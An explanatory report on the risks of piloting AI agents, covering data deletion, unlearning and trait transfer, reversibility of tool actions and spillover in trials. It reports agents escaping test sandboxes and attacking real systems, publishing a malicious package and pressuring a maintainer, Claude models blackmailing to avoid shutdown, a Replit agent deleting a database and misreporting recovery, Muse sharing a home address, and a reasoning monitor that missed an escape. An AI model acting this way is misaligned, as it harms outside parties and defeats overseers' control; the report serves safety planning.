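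Restricting access seems to postpone distillation. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. The company can only count attempts it detects, and it apparently missed the forum group for two weeks, but a campaign of millions of exchanges would be much harder to overlook. The protection ends quickly once a model is generally released. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

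## Whether data can be withdrawn once it has spread

Suppose a homeowner writes to a permit office that is piloting an agent. She wants a ground-floor bathroom because her husband has Parkinson's disease and will soon struggle with the stairs. A month later she regrets mentioning his illness and asks the office to delete the message, which EU law allows participants in a formal test to do. By then the information may exist in six places.

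| Copy | Who can delete it | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's log | The vendor, unless a court forbids it | An audit, or the vendor's word |
| The agent's memory | The office or the vendor, if they find every summary | A search of all the stored files |
| A partner's database | The partner | An inspection, if the contract allows one |
| A public web page | The office, though archives control their own copies | A web search, which misses private copies |
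| A training set | Everyone who has downloaded it | A search of each copy, if its holder agrees |
| A later model | Nobody directly, though the developer can retrain it | Tests that may find the information but cannot prove it is gone |

If each holder independently had a 90% chance of removing its copy completely, the chance that all six did so would be only 53%.

### Logs and the agent's memory

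Vendors usually log what customers send. Under the terms in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes business customers' API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions that include legal obligations.

The legal exception applied in May 2025, when the magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). Someone who deleted a ChatGPT conversation that June would have seen it disappear from the screen while OpenAI kept a copy. The duty ended on 26 September, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), but in October the company was still holding some data from April to September. Customers with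 zero-retention agreements were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their data. For a pilot with sensitive records, such an agreement is much better protection than a promise to delete.

Data is harder to remove from an agent's memory than from a log. The memory is stored text that the software retrieves and adds to later prompts, and the model writes much of it. The model might turn the homeowner's message into a note about her household, then include that note in a weekly summary. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted secrets in long conversations, deleted the messages that contained them, then searched everything left in storage and recovered 70 of 71 secrets. One widely available memory program, mem0, wrote the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

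Ameur and colleagues address this by encrypting each memory with a key computed from the keys of everything in the model's input when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to the homeowner's message then makes every summary based on that message unreadable, including the copies in backups. They recovered none of the secrets with this system in place.

This kind of deletion also removes memories that contain none of the deleted information. If users delete a share p of their messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. When users delete 1%, the expected loss is therefore about 73% for summaries based on 130 messages and 4% for notes based on four. The measured losses were close to this, at 73% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8% when it read four messages at a time. An office that expects deletion requests should therefore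 have its agent take notes on small pieces of text.

Encryption cannot remove what other records reveal. The homeowner's file may also mention grab rails, a wide doorway and a site visit rescheduled around a neurology appointment. For *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 456 secrets of this kind, each stated outright somewhere and deducible from other messages. They then deleted the outright statement and everything the system had derived from it. In one design, the assistant could answer questions about over 90% of the secrets before deletion and about 60% afterward. But when the researchers gave the model the surviving evidence directly, it worked out 85–99% of the secrets across all the designs.

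Deleting ten more messages chosen by a language model still left 39–76% of the secrets recoverable, although deleting the right five would always have been enough. Zhang and colleagues deliberately scattered about eight clues per secret, so many real secrets are probably easier to remove. But staff who check a deletion by asking the agent about the husband's health could easily get a reassuring answer while the clues remain in storage.

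### Partners, web pages and training sets

If the office has sent the application to a county disability service, it can ask the county to delete the record but cannot delete it itself. Patients similarly depend on a partner to delete their records when a hospital shares them for a pilot, as London's Royal Free did. The office at least needs a list of what it sent and to whom, so that it knows whom to ask.

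A public page can spread much further. In 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users make shared conversations discoverable through search engines, then withdrew the feature, calling it a short-lived experiment (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). OpenAI had nearly 50,000 conversations removed from Google's index. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) then found 110,000 in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, which OpenAI did not control. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* counted conversations from several companies' chatbots.

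Many AI developers train on pages collected by the nonprofit Common Crawl. Common Crawl says it acts promptly on removal requests but cannot edit its archive files after publishing them. It agreed to remove New York Times articles, yet The Atlantic later found some still available, according to Press Gazette. Common Crawl denies misleading publishers. Even complete removal from its servers would not affect files that others had already downloaded.

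A page can also enter a training set years after it was published. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images whose curators drew on Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. The curators distribute a list of web addresses and a program that fetches the images. If someone takes a picture off the web, later users of the list cannot fetch it, but anyone who already downloaded it still has it.

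Conversations can reach a training set more directly. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default, so an office's contracted service may be fairly safe. A clerk who pastes the homeowner's letter into a personal account may create a larger risk. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep consumers' chats in de-identified form for up to five years if they allow training. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from a training run already in progress or from a finished model.

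### Why deleting a record leaves the weights unchanged

During training, a developer shows the model one batch of text after another and adjusts the weights slightly each time. In its simplest form, each adjustment is

w_new = w_old − η × g(w_old, x)

where w stands for the weights, x for the batch, g for the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest, and η for the size of the step. The developer can delete x from the training set afterwards, but the weights keep the adjustment. Subtracting that one adjustment would not fully undo it either, because every later adjustment started from weights that x had already changed.

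A letter that appears once among billions of documents may leave no recoverable trace. But models do memorise some private information, and the homeowner can't easily find out whether they have memorised hers.

The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the record. In the experiments on web text described below, training a fairly small model of 6.9 billion parameters took about 20,000 hours on one advanced chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, honouring a single request this way would cost $40,000. It would be more sensible for a developer to collect requests and leave all those records out of its next model, but people would keep using the old model in the meantime. The new model could also learn the same fact from a copy that nobody had deleted.

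Approximate unlearning takes less computation. The developer trains the existing model a little further so that it stops giving the unwanted answer, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five such methods on invented people with invented birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers. They first trained a model to memorise all these details, then made it "forget" some of them.

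One method made the correct characters of the selected postcodes extremely unlikely, so the model answered questions about them with nonsense and the method appeared completely successful. But the researchers recovered about 97% of the postcodes, scored character by character, by restricting the model's choices to letters and digits and picking the least likely one at each step. Another method taught the model to answer "I don't know". Its score for forgetting birth years fell from 82% to 3% when the researchers allowed only digits that could form a plausible year.

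The same attack scored around the level of chance against a model that Hu and colleagues had retrained without the selected details. This supports retraining, but the comparison was small (the postcode test covered only five people) and repeated only the last stage of training. The attack also requires the probabilities the model gives to unlikely characters, which ordinary users of a hosted service rarely see but anyone who has downloaded the weights can see in full.

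Attackers who have the model's weights can also train it further to recover removed knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evaluations in which this restored more than 88% of what leading unlearning methods had supposedly removed. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested one method in five languages and found that just changing the language of a question could change whether the model seemed to have forgotten a fact.

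Unlearning methods may well improve, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) identifies a limit that would remain. Models generalise beyond their training data, so information removed from the weights can still appear in an answer. A model that had never seen the homeowner's letter might still guess an illness from the bathroom plans.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

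A pilot also produces data, and a vendor may want to train its next model on the agent's outputs. Deleting the homeowner's details from those outputs would protect her privacy, but training on them might still pass on behavioral tendencies from the agent's model to the new one.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded the 23–38% of answers that broke the required format and trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student started as a copy of the same base model and never saw the instruction about owls. Yet it often came to prefer owls, as *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes. Code and written reasoning could also carry a trait.

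Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting with the same weights. If they do, training one to imitate the other's numbers also tends to make it more like the other in unrelated ways. Their attempts to transfer traits between models with different starting points mostly failed.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition on small models by varying the initial weights and the order of the training data. They counted a run as a transfer only if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison model did.

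| What teacher and student shared | Runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. The last row includes one increase of 61 points, so using an unrelated model reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. A company that trains a successor from the same base model as its pilot system is the most exposed.

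The training method matters too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. They found it when they used LoRA, a common and inexpensive technique that trains a small add-on to the weights, but not when they adjusted all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the student's general instructions changed between training and testing. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the student chose the teacher's favourite animal 87% of the time after training the smallest add-on and 3% after full training. But Feng's team also found that more data strengthened the transfer, and Tang and colleagues obtained it with full training in a small model. Calling the effect an artifact seems too dismissive because many developers use the technique that produces it.

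The trait can also last for several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained each new copy of a base model on numbers generated by the previous one. When asked to choose an animal, the first copy mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the untouched base model never did. Without its usual general instructions, the tenth copy never mentioned owls either, though measurements of its internal activity still showed the trait. Conditions were favourable because the researchers had picked two of their three starting models partly for having more output that passed the filter.

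A vendor therefore cannot establish that pilot data is harmless just by reading it. But none of this shows that a permit agent's bad habits would spread in the same way, because a fondness for owls is much simpler than, say, a tendency to approve weak applications.

### What later models learn from text about AI

Pilots also generate news reports, complaints and published transcripts, all of which later models may be trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model from scratch to test whether such text affects behaviour. They then gave each version scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

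A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text reduced the rate to 31%. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AI, about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, while adding a similar amount about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. On questions from sources the invented documents had not covered, the documents about well-behaved AI still helped a great deal, but those about badly behaved AI made no difference.

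Anthropic gave a similar account of its own models in May 2026. In fictional tests, some Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the company's safety training had too few examples of a model using tools, so Claude fell back on expectations from its earlier training. In their view, it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI character might. They suspect it learned this mostly from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

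Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories of AI behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad ones caused the problem, because Kutasov and colleagues did not train a Claude without science fiction for comparison. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is better evidence of a harmful effect, although it used a much smaller model.

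Organisations should not hide failed pilots to keep later models from reading about them. Other planners need those reports, and in this experiment adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones.

The influence of early chatbot transcripts is harder to establish. Archived chats can reach training sets. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Transcripts on the web could explain this, but so could distillation, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

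Repeated training on model output can also reduce quality, because each generation of models copies the errors of the last and loses some of the variety in human writing. Researchers call this model collapse, and it is mainly a danger when new output replaces the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that when developers keep the human data and add model output to it, the error levels off instead of growing. One pilot is unlikely to produce enough text to matter, but an office that lets an agent write all its letters should keep its old letters written by people.

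### Keeping the data inside the pilot

An office can begin with invented applicants, as Hu and colleagues did in their unlearning tests. This is the safest approach because the records contain nothing private, so a leak harms nobody. It works only until real people take part. It also tests the agent only on letters the testers thought to write, and they might not have thought of a woman who mentions her husband's illness when applying for a bathroom.

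Once real applications arrive, software can remove personal details before anything reaches the log. OpenAI (2026) offers a small model for this, called Privacy Filter. Such tools are most useful for names and account numbers, and a sentence about the stairs may get through. The office also cannot apply the filter to copies that have already left.

Retention limits can still help after a pilot starts, but only with copies that the office or its vendor controls. They can also delete records before a fault is found. If faults take 60 days on average to come to light, and each undiscovered fault has the same chance of being found on any given day, only 39% will surface before a 30-day log expires. For the rest, the office may no longer be able to tell which applicants the agent wronged. A reasonable compromise is for the vendor to keep nothing and the office to keep a restricted log of the agent's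 decisions, without the letters, until the appeal period ends.

Records of origin make later deletion easier if staff start them on the first day. The office would note which messages contributed to each summary, which partners received them and which text the agent wrote. A developer could then leave all of it out of a training set. The method fails for copies that lack the label, which web archives and crawlers may produce.

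Developers have to filter a training set before training on it. Filtering works well for removing a known name or document, but less well for removing a model's habits. In experiments that Feng and colleagues describe, a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary questions. Filters, including a language model told what to look for, removed answers that hinted at the preference, yet student models still acquired it. Later work found faint clues in the remaining text, so better filters might catch more. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) similarly advises developers to check synthetic data for hidden traits as well as visibly bad actions.

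If a developer discovers a problem after training a hosted model, it can retrain the model and move its customers to the new version, but it cannot make anyone switch from a model whose weights it has published.

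## Whether actions taken through tools can be contained and undone

A permit office can delete an agent's notes, but the agent may already have acted on them by emailing a builder, booking an inspector or paying a bill. The office can undo some of these actions more fully than others.

| Action by the agent | What staff can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a file that has a version history | Restore the earlier version exactly | Decisions people made from the wrong version |
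| Pays a bill twice or orders the wrong sign | Ask for a refund or return the goods | Fees, delay and an annoyed supplier |
| Sends an applicant's home address to a stranger | Apologise and ask the stranger to delete it | The stranger's knowledge of the address |

In Bergen's ranking, restoring the file is reconstruction. Once a stranger has read the address, only shielding or compensating the applicant is left.

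An action can become harder to undo as time passes. Staff can often cancel a payment before the bank processes it. Correcting a building plan overnight, before anyone uses it, causes no trouble, but a builder who has already downloaded the wrong version may pour concrete within days. An action can also have effects that aren't obvious from the command. Marking an application incomplete changes one database field, which is easy to change back, but in some offices it also automatically sends the applicant a letter. Staff therefore need to classify an action by all its effects.

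### Checkpoints, compensation and delay

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. Suppose the office saves a checkpoint of its permit database at midnight, and the agent wrongly closes 40 applications at nine the next morning. If staff restore the checkpoint at three in the afternoon, the 40 applications reopen, but everything the clerks entered that day is lost. A log of individual changes is better because it lets staff reverse the agent's 40 changes and keep the rest. If a clerk has since edited one of those records, someone has to decide which change to keep. Neither method can undo effects outside the office's own systems, such as 40 rejection letters the database has already sent.

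A compensating transaction is a second action that offsets the first. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed running long jobs as "sagas", chains of small steps that each have a compensating step. If an agent reserves an inspector, charges the fee and then finds that the site address doesn't exist, the software would work backwards, refunding the fee and then releasing the inspector.

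The accounts balance after compensation, but other people may have reacted in the meantime. A builder who saw no free inspector that morning may have booked one for the following week. Compensation can also fail, as when a supplier refuses a refund. It therefore makes sense to put any step that can't be compensated for well, such as telling the applicant that the permit is approved, last.

Delayed execution holds an action in a queue before carrying it out, as some email programs do for a few seconds after the user clicks "send". Staff can cancel the action if they notice a mistake in that time. Suppose they take ten minutes on average to notice, with the same chance of noticing in any minute. A 30-minute delay would then stop 95% of bad messages. If they take a day on average, it would stop only 2%. The delay also holds up good messages, which hardly matters for a permit letter but would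 be unacceptable for a sepsis alarm.

A few researchers have tried such methods with agents. In *GoEX* (2024), Patil, Zhang and colleagues argue that people can judge what an agent has done more easily than what it is about to do, provided they can undo the result or limit the damage, and they built a prototype on this principle. In *Stratus* (2025), Chen, Pan and colleagues tested a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing services. If a repair makes the service worse, the agents undo it and try something else. Their success rate on two sets of practice faults was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. This is encouraging, but Stratus also differed from those agents in other ways, and the test systems had no customers who might receive a wrong message.

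In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database, despite an instruction to change nothing. The agent reported that the database could not be rolled back, but Lemkin tried anyway and the rollback worked. A user who trusted the agent's report would have given up on data that could be recovered.

### What agents reached during tests in 2026

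In 2026 several organisations had to look for or repair damage after agents acted on outside systems during tests. Most of these tests measured hacking ability by having an agent try to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Evaluators usually turn off some safeguards in such tests to measure the most a model can do.

The largest case became public on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents were in a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, and they were apparently looking for the answers to the test. According to a later OpenAI technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the production "workers" that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other services.

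The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days later, and the company added a fourth case in September. All four happened in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

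| Claude model | What it reached outside the test |
|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | One organisation's system, where it changed account settings and read one person's information |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs; it downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that installed a malicious package it had published, then a security company's database |
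| Internal research model | One company's application; it stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

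The rate of such incidents varied widely. Anthropic's first search of 141,006 runs found six in which a model broke into a real system, or about one in 23,500. In the AISI tests, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The set-ups explain much of the difference. AISI had opened the internet connection, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. Neither figure is a good estimate of the rate to expect in a permit office.

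The false tip in Philadelphia came from work unrelated to hacking tests, in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form or worked around a restriction on a real website. The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact.

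### Who noticed first

| Case | Who discovered it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Less than a week |
| First three Anthropic cases | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | About three months for the earliest |
| Fourth Anthropic case | Anthropic, gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| AISI tests | AISI's security monitoring | Three days |
| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic | Police heard after 81 days |

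Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and described it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it still did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack to their own test until 20 July, after Hugging Face had contained it.

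OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, staff found that the agents had taken control of an internal software service. Staff took the service offline, fixed several weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again the next day.

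Faster alarms alone would not have solved this problem. In June, people who could have stopped the test knew something was wrong but misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. With a stopping rule written in advance, whoever was on call would not have had to judge the seriousness themselves.

Anthropic started its search on 23 July and found three cases within a day. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, though at first it could reach only two, neither of which had noticed anything. Pilot planners should therefore be wary of treating a lack of outside complaints as evidence that nothing went wrong.

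The first search also missed a batch of transcripts. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, and discovered the January case in them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the same four cases and no others as severe.

This is fairly reassuring about other cases of the same kind. However, a search for internet access would miss some kinds of harm, and a model reviewing transcripts of related models could make some of the same errors they do. The search was possible only because Anthropic had kept records that a 30-day limit would have erased.

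### What people could repair

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding an entire group of servers and its database and storage. They also locked away the weights of the research model behind most of the intrusion and stopped all training and use of it.

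Rebuilding was wise, because agents can leave behind things that staff don't know about. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting the known accounts would not have removed those keys.

The agents had also copied private data and put some of it in public repositories. Hugging Face could restore its machines almost completely, but it could not fully restore the data's secrecy. Even if it deletes the repositories and changes its passwords, it is hard to prove that nobody else copied the data.

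The package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. By then, 15 systems had run the code, and the model had used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The company could change the credentials afterwards, but it could not undo the access.

AISI stopped its tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm, but the agents had started going out of bounds three days earlier. It then worked with GitHub, where the agents had been active, to remove what they had left and notify the users they had contacted. AISI found no resulting harm. If a maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it might have spread to everyone who used the project, and removing it from all their computers would have been much harder.

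In Philadelphia, police found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. A filter built for ordinary nuisance messages had prevented the harm. If the tip had got through, the police could have discarded it later, but they could not have recovered the hours spent on it or taken back a call to the victim's family.

### How far the test accidents apply to pilots

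Someone planning a pilot could reasonably object that nobody will tell a permit agent to break into a network. The hacking test in the Hugging Face case also ran without the safeguards from OpenAI's earlier limited deployment of the same research model. OpenAI had let a few of its staff use the model in that deployment, which it paused and then resumed with better monitoring. It says the guardrails in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

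Anthropic tested this claim on its own cases. The hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and the filters that stop dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of the three. These are developers' own checks on cases they already knew about, but the results suggest that the same models would have done less damage as ordinary products.

The incidents are better evidence of how planners get limits wrong. For months, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the supposedly offline machines were online. The permit office could make the same mistake with an agent meant only to draft letters, if its account also has permission to send them.

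Planners also cannot rely on an agent to notice that it has crossed a boundary. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty set-ups and argued that its models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. When staff recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still too often for them to be trusted.

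In the January case, the agent also tried to abandon its task after accidentally putting its target out of reach, but the test software prevented it from doing so, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The agent then broke into a real system and stopped only when its computing budget ran out. An agent in a pilot needs a way to abandon a task and call a person.

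### Muse and the keyboard buyer

Meta released Muse, a personal assistant that can act on a user's behalf, in the United States on 22 September 2026. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, within a week, Muse had given a user's home address to a stranger and arranged for him to visit.

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) recounts an incident reported by the Guardian. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, had listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. When a buyer asked about it, Muse replied in Robb's name, agreed on a price and sent him an address in Toronto. The buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", but Robb was not at home and knew nothing about the visit. The family left after 20 minutes. Robb did not write to the buyer himself until about a day later.

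Robb says that he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. According to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether the agent had exceeded its permissions. Whether it did matters less for containment than for deciding who was at fault, because a user who doesn't remember giving a permission won't think to watch what the agent does with it.

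This was a product launch, for which Bot Mutiny reports three million downloads, so the incident doesn't show how often a small pilot would go wrong. It is still more relevant to ordinary use than the hacking tests, because the agent was doing the job it was sold for and no attacker was involved. Robb could cancel the sale, and someone could pay the buyer for his wasted trip, but the buyer still knows where Robb lives. The buyer had also never chosen to deal with an AI system and thought he was writing to Robb. Meta had launched Muse in the United States, but the incident took place in Canada.

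### What a late discovery costs

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour, day and night. Of these, 2% affect people or systems outside the office, and 10% of those external actions are irreversible. The hourly number of irreversible external actions is

200 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.4

If the agent develops a fault and nobody notices for 72 days (1,728 hours), it will take about 691 irreversible external actions in that time. If someone stops it within an hour, the expected number is 0.4, and the chance that it will have taken none is about two in three.

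Most of the 691 irreversible actions may be good. If the fault spoils one action in a hundred, about seven of them will be wrong. To find those seven, staff would have to check roughly 6,900 external actions, which at two minutes each would take about 230 hours, or nearly six weeks for one person. If the agent worked only 40 hours a week, it would take about 165 irreversible external actions instead of 691. Switching it off at night and at weekends is therefore an easy precaution, and it also ensures that someone is around when the agent acts.

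The calculation treats all irreversible actions alike, although some do far more damage than others. Publishing the package was a single action, but the package reached 15 outside systems within an hour. Even very fast detection may be too slow for such actions, so the office would do better to prevent them.

### Stopping the action beforehand

Supporters of containment can reply that most of these incidents were preventable. Anthropic believes its four cases would not have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

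Anthropic now asks outside partners who run such tests to keep them offline by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Before the real runs, the partner should also confirm that the task is solvable and have the model try to escape under close human supervision. Instructions should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence can be false, as it was in all four cases, and a model that discovers this still hasn't been told to stay offline.

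OpenAI's case shows the limits of this approach. Its agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through an internal service for installing software, which was connected to the outside. If a test environment has even one useful connection, someone needs to examine that connection as carefully as the barriers that isolate the environment.

In a pilot, narrow permissions achieve much of what better fault detection would. The permit office might, for example, let the agent change only the applications assigned to it. If that cut the agent's external actions from 2% to 0.2% of the total, the number of irreversible ones over 72 days would fall from 691 to 69, even if nobody got better at noticing faults.

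Requiring a person to approve consequential actions in advance can also be practical. In the example, only four of the agent's 200 actions an hour are external. At two minutes each, approving those four takes eight minutes for every hour of the agent's work, while approving all 200 would take almost seven hours. If the reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, the number of wrong and irreversible actions falls from seven to less than one, even if the fault takes just as long to find.

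This assumes that the reviewer keeps paying attention, which is difficult when nearly every request is fine. It also assumes that the software correctly identifies which actions are consequential. A rule that covered emails and payments but treated web forms as harmless would have let the Philadelphia tip through.

Software can detect actions that people miss. After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspect. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

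A different monitor, which reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore advises partners to monitor not only reasoning but also actions and network traffic, where an outgoing email leaves the same record whatever the agent believed when it sent it.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. AISI no longer grants access by default in its hacking tests and requires a reason for each exception. These measures prevent most of the 2026 incidents from recurring, but they make the tests somewhat less realistic. AISI had originally allowed access because a human attacker would have it.

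A pilot can't stay offline permanently, because its planners want to know what happens when real people receive the agent's messages. As they widen the agent's permissions, they can start with changes that staff can undo completely, then add bookings and small payments that staff can reverse at a known cost. Actions that nobody can undo would still need a person's approval. Robb, for example, would have had to approve with one tap on his phone before Muse gave out his address.

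## Whether users and other agents carry effects outside the pilot

Muse sent Robb's address to one buyer, and as far as anyone knows it went no further. Other effects spread, as when a homeowner repeats to her neighbour what a permit chatbot told her, or an agent copies a shortcut from another agent's work. Narrow permissions do little to stop this, because people and agents can pass these effects on just by reading and talking.

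### Comparing users with non-users

In statistics, interference occurs when one person's outcome depends on whether other people received the treatment. In the simplest trials, researchers assume there is no interference. They give a tool to some people, compare them with people who didn't get it, and treat the difference as the tool's effect.

Suppose a town has 1,000 homeowners who are each about to build a deck, and the permit office gives 100 of them a chatbot. The chatbot wrongly tells some users that low decks need no permit. Without the chatbot, 2% of all the homeowners would have built illegally, but 10% of its users now do. Some users repeat the advice to their neighbours, and the rate among the other 900 homeowners rises to 6%.

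| Group | People | Illegal decks without the pilot | Illegal decks with the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Non-users | 900 | 18 | 54 |

The pilot has caused 44 illegal decks, 8 among users and 36 among everyone else. But an analyst who compares the rate of illegal decks among users (10%) with the rate among non-users (6%) concludes that the chatbot caused four illegal decks among its 100 users. The comparison leaves out the 36 decks among non-users. It also halves the harm to users, because it measures them against people the chatbot has already misled. If the false information spread until both groups reached 10%, the analyst would find no harm.

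When users compete for something scarce, a useless tool can look good. Suppose an agent books inspections for 200 builders and their average wait falls from ten days to six, while the average for the other 800 rises from ten to 11. Comparing the two groups shows a gain of five days, but the average wait across all 1,000 builders is still ten days. Researchers sometimes find such effects in trials of public policies too.

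Comparing the town's figures with those from the previous year would reveal some of this. But illegal decks may also have increased for another reason, such as a new zoning rule or a warm spring.

### Assigning whole towns

A common remedy is to assign whole groups instead of individuals. The planners might give the chatbot to everyone in ten towns, withhold it in ten others, and compare the towns. If people mostly talk to others in their own town, the comparison includes the effects they pass on to each other.

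This loses a lot of information, because people in the same town resemble each other and experience the same local events. To adjust for this, statisticians usually divide the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 20 towns of 1,000 people and a ρ of 0.02, the 20,000 participants provide about as much information as 950 independent ones. A pilot in a single town has no other towns to average over, so one unusual local event could explain the whole result.

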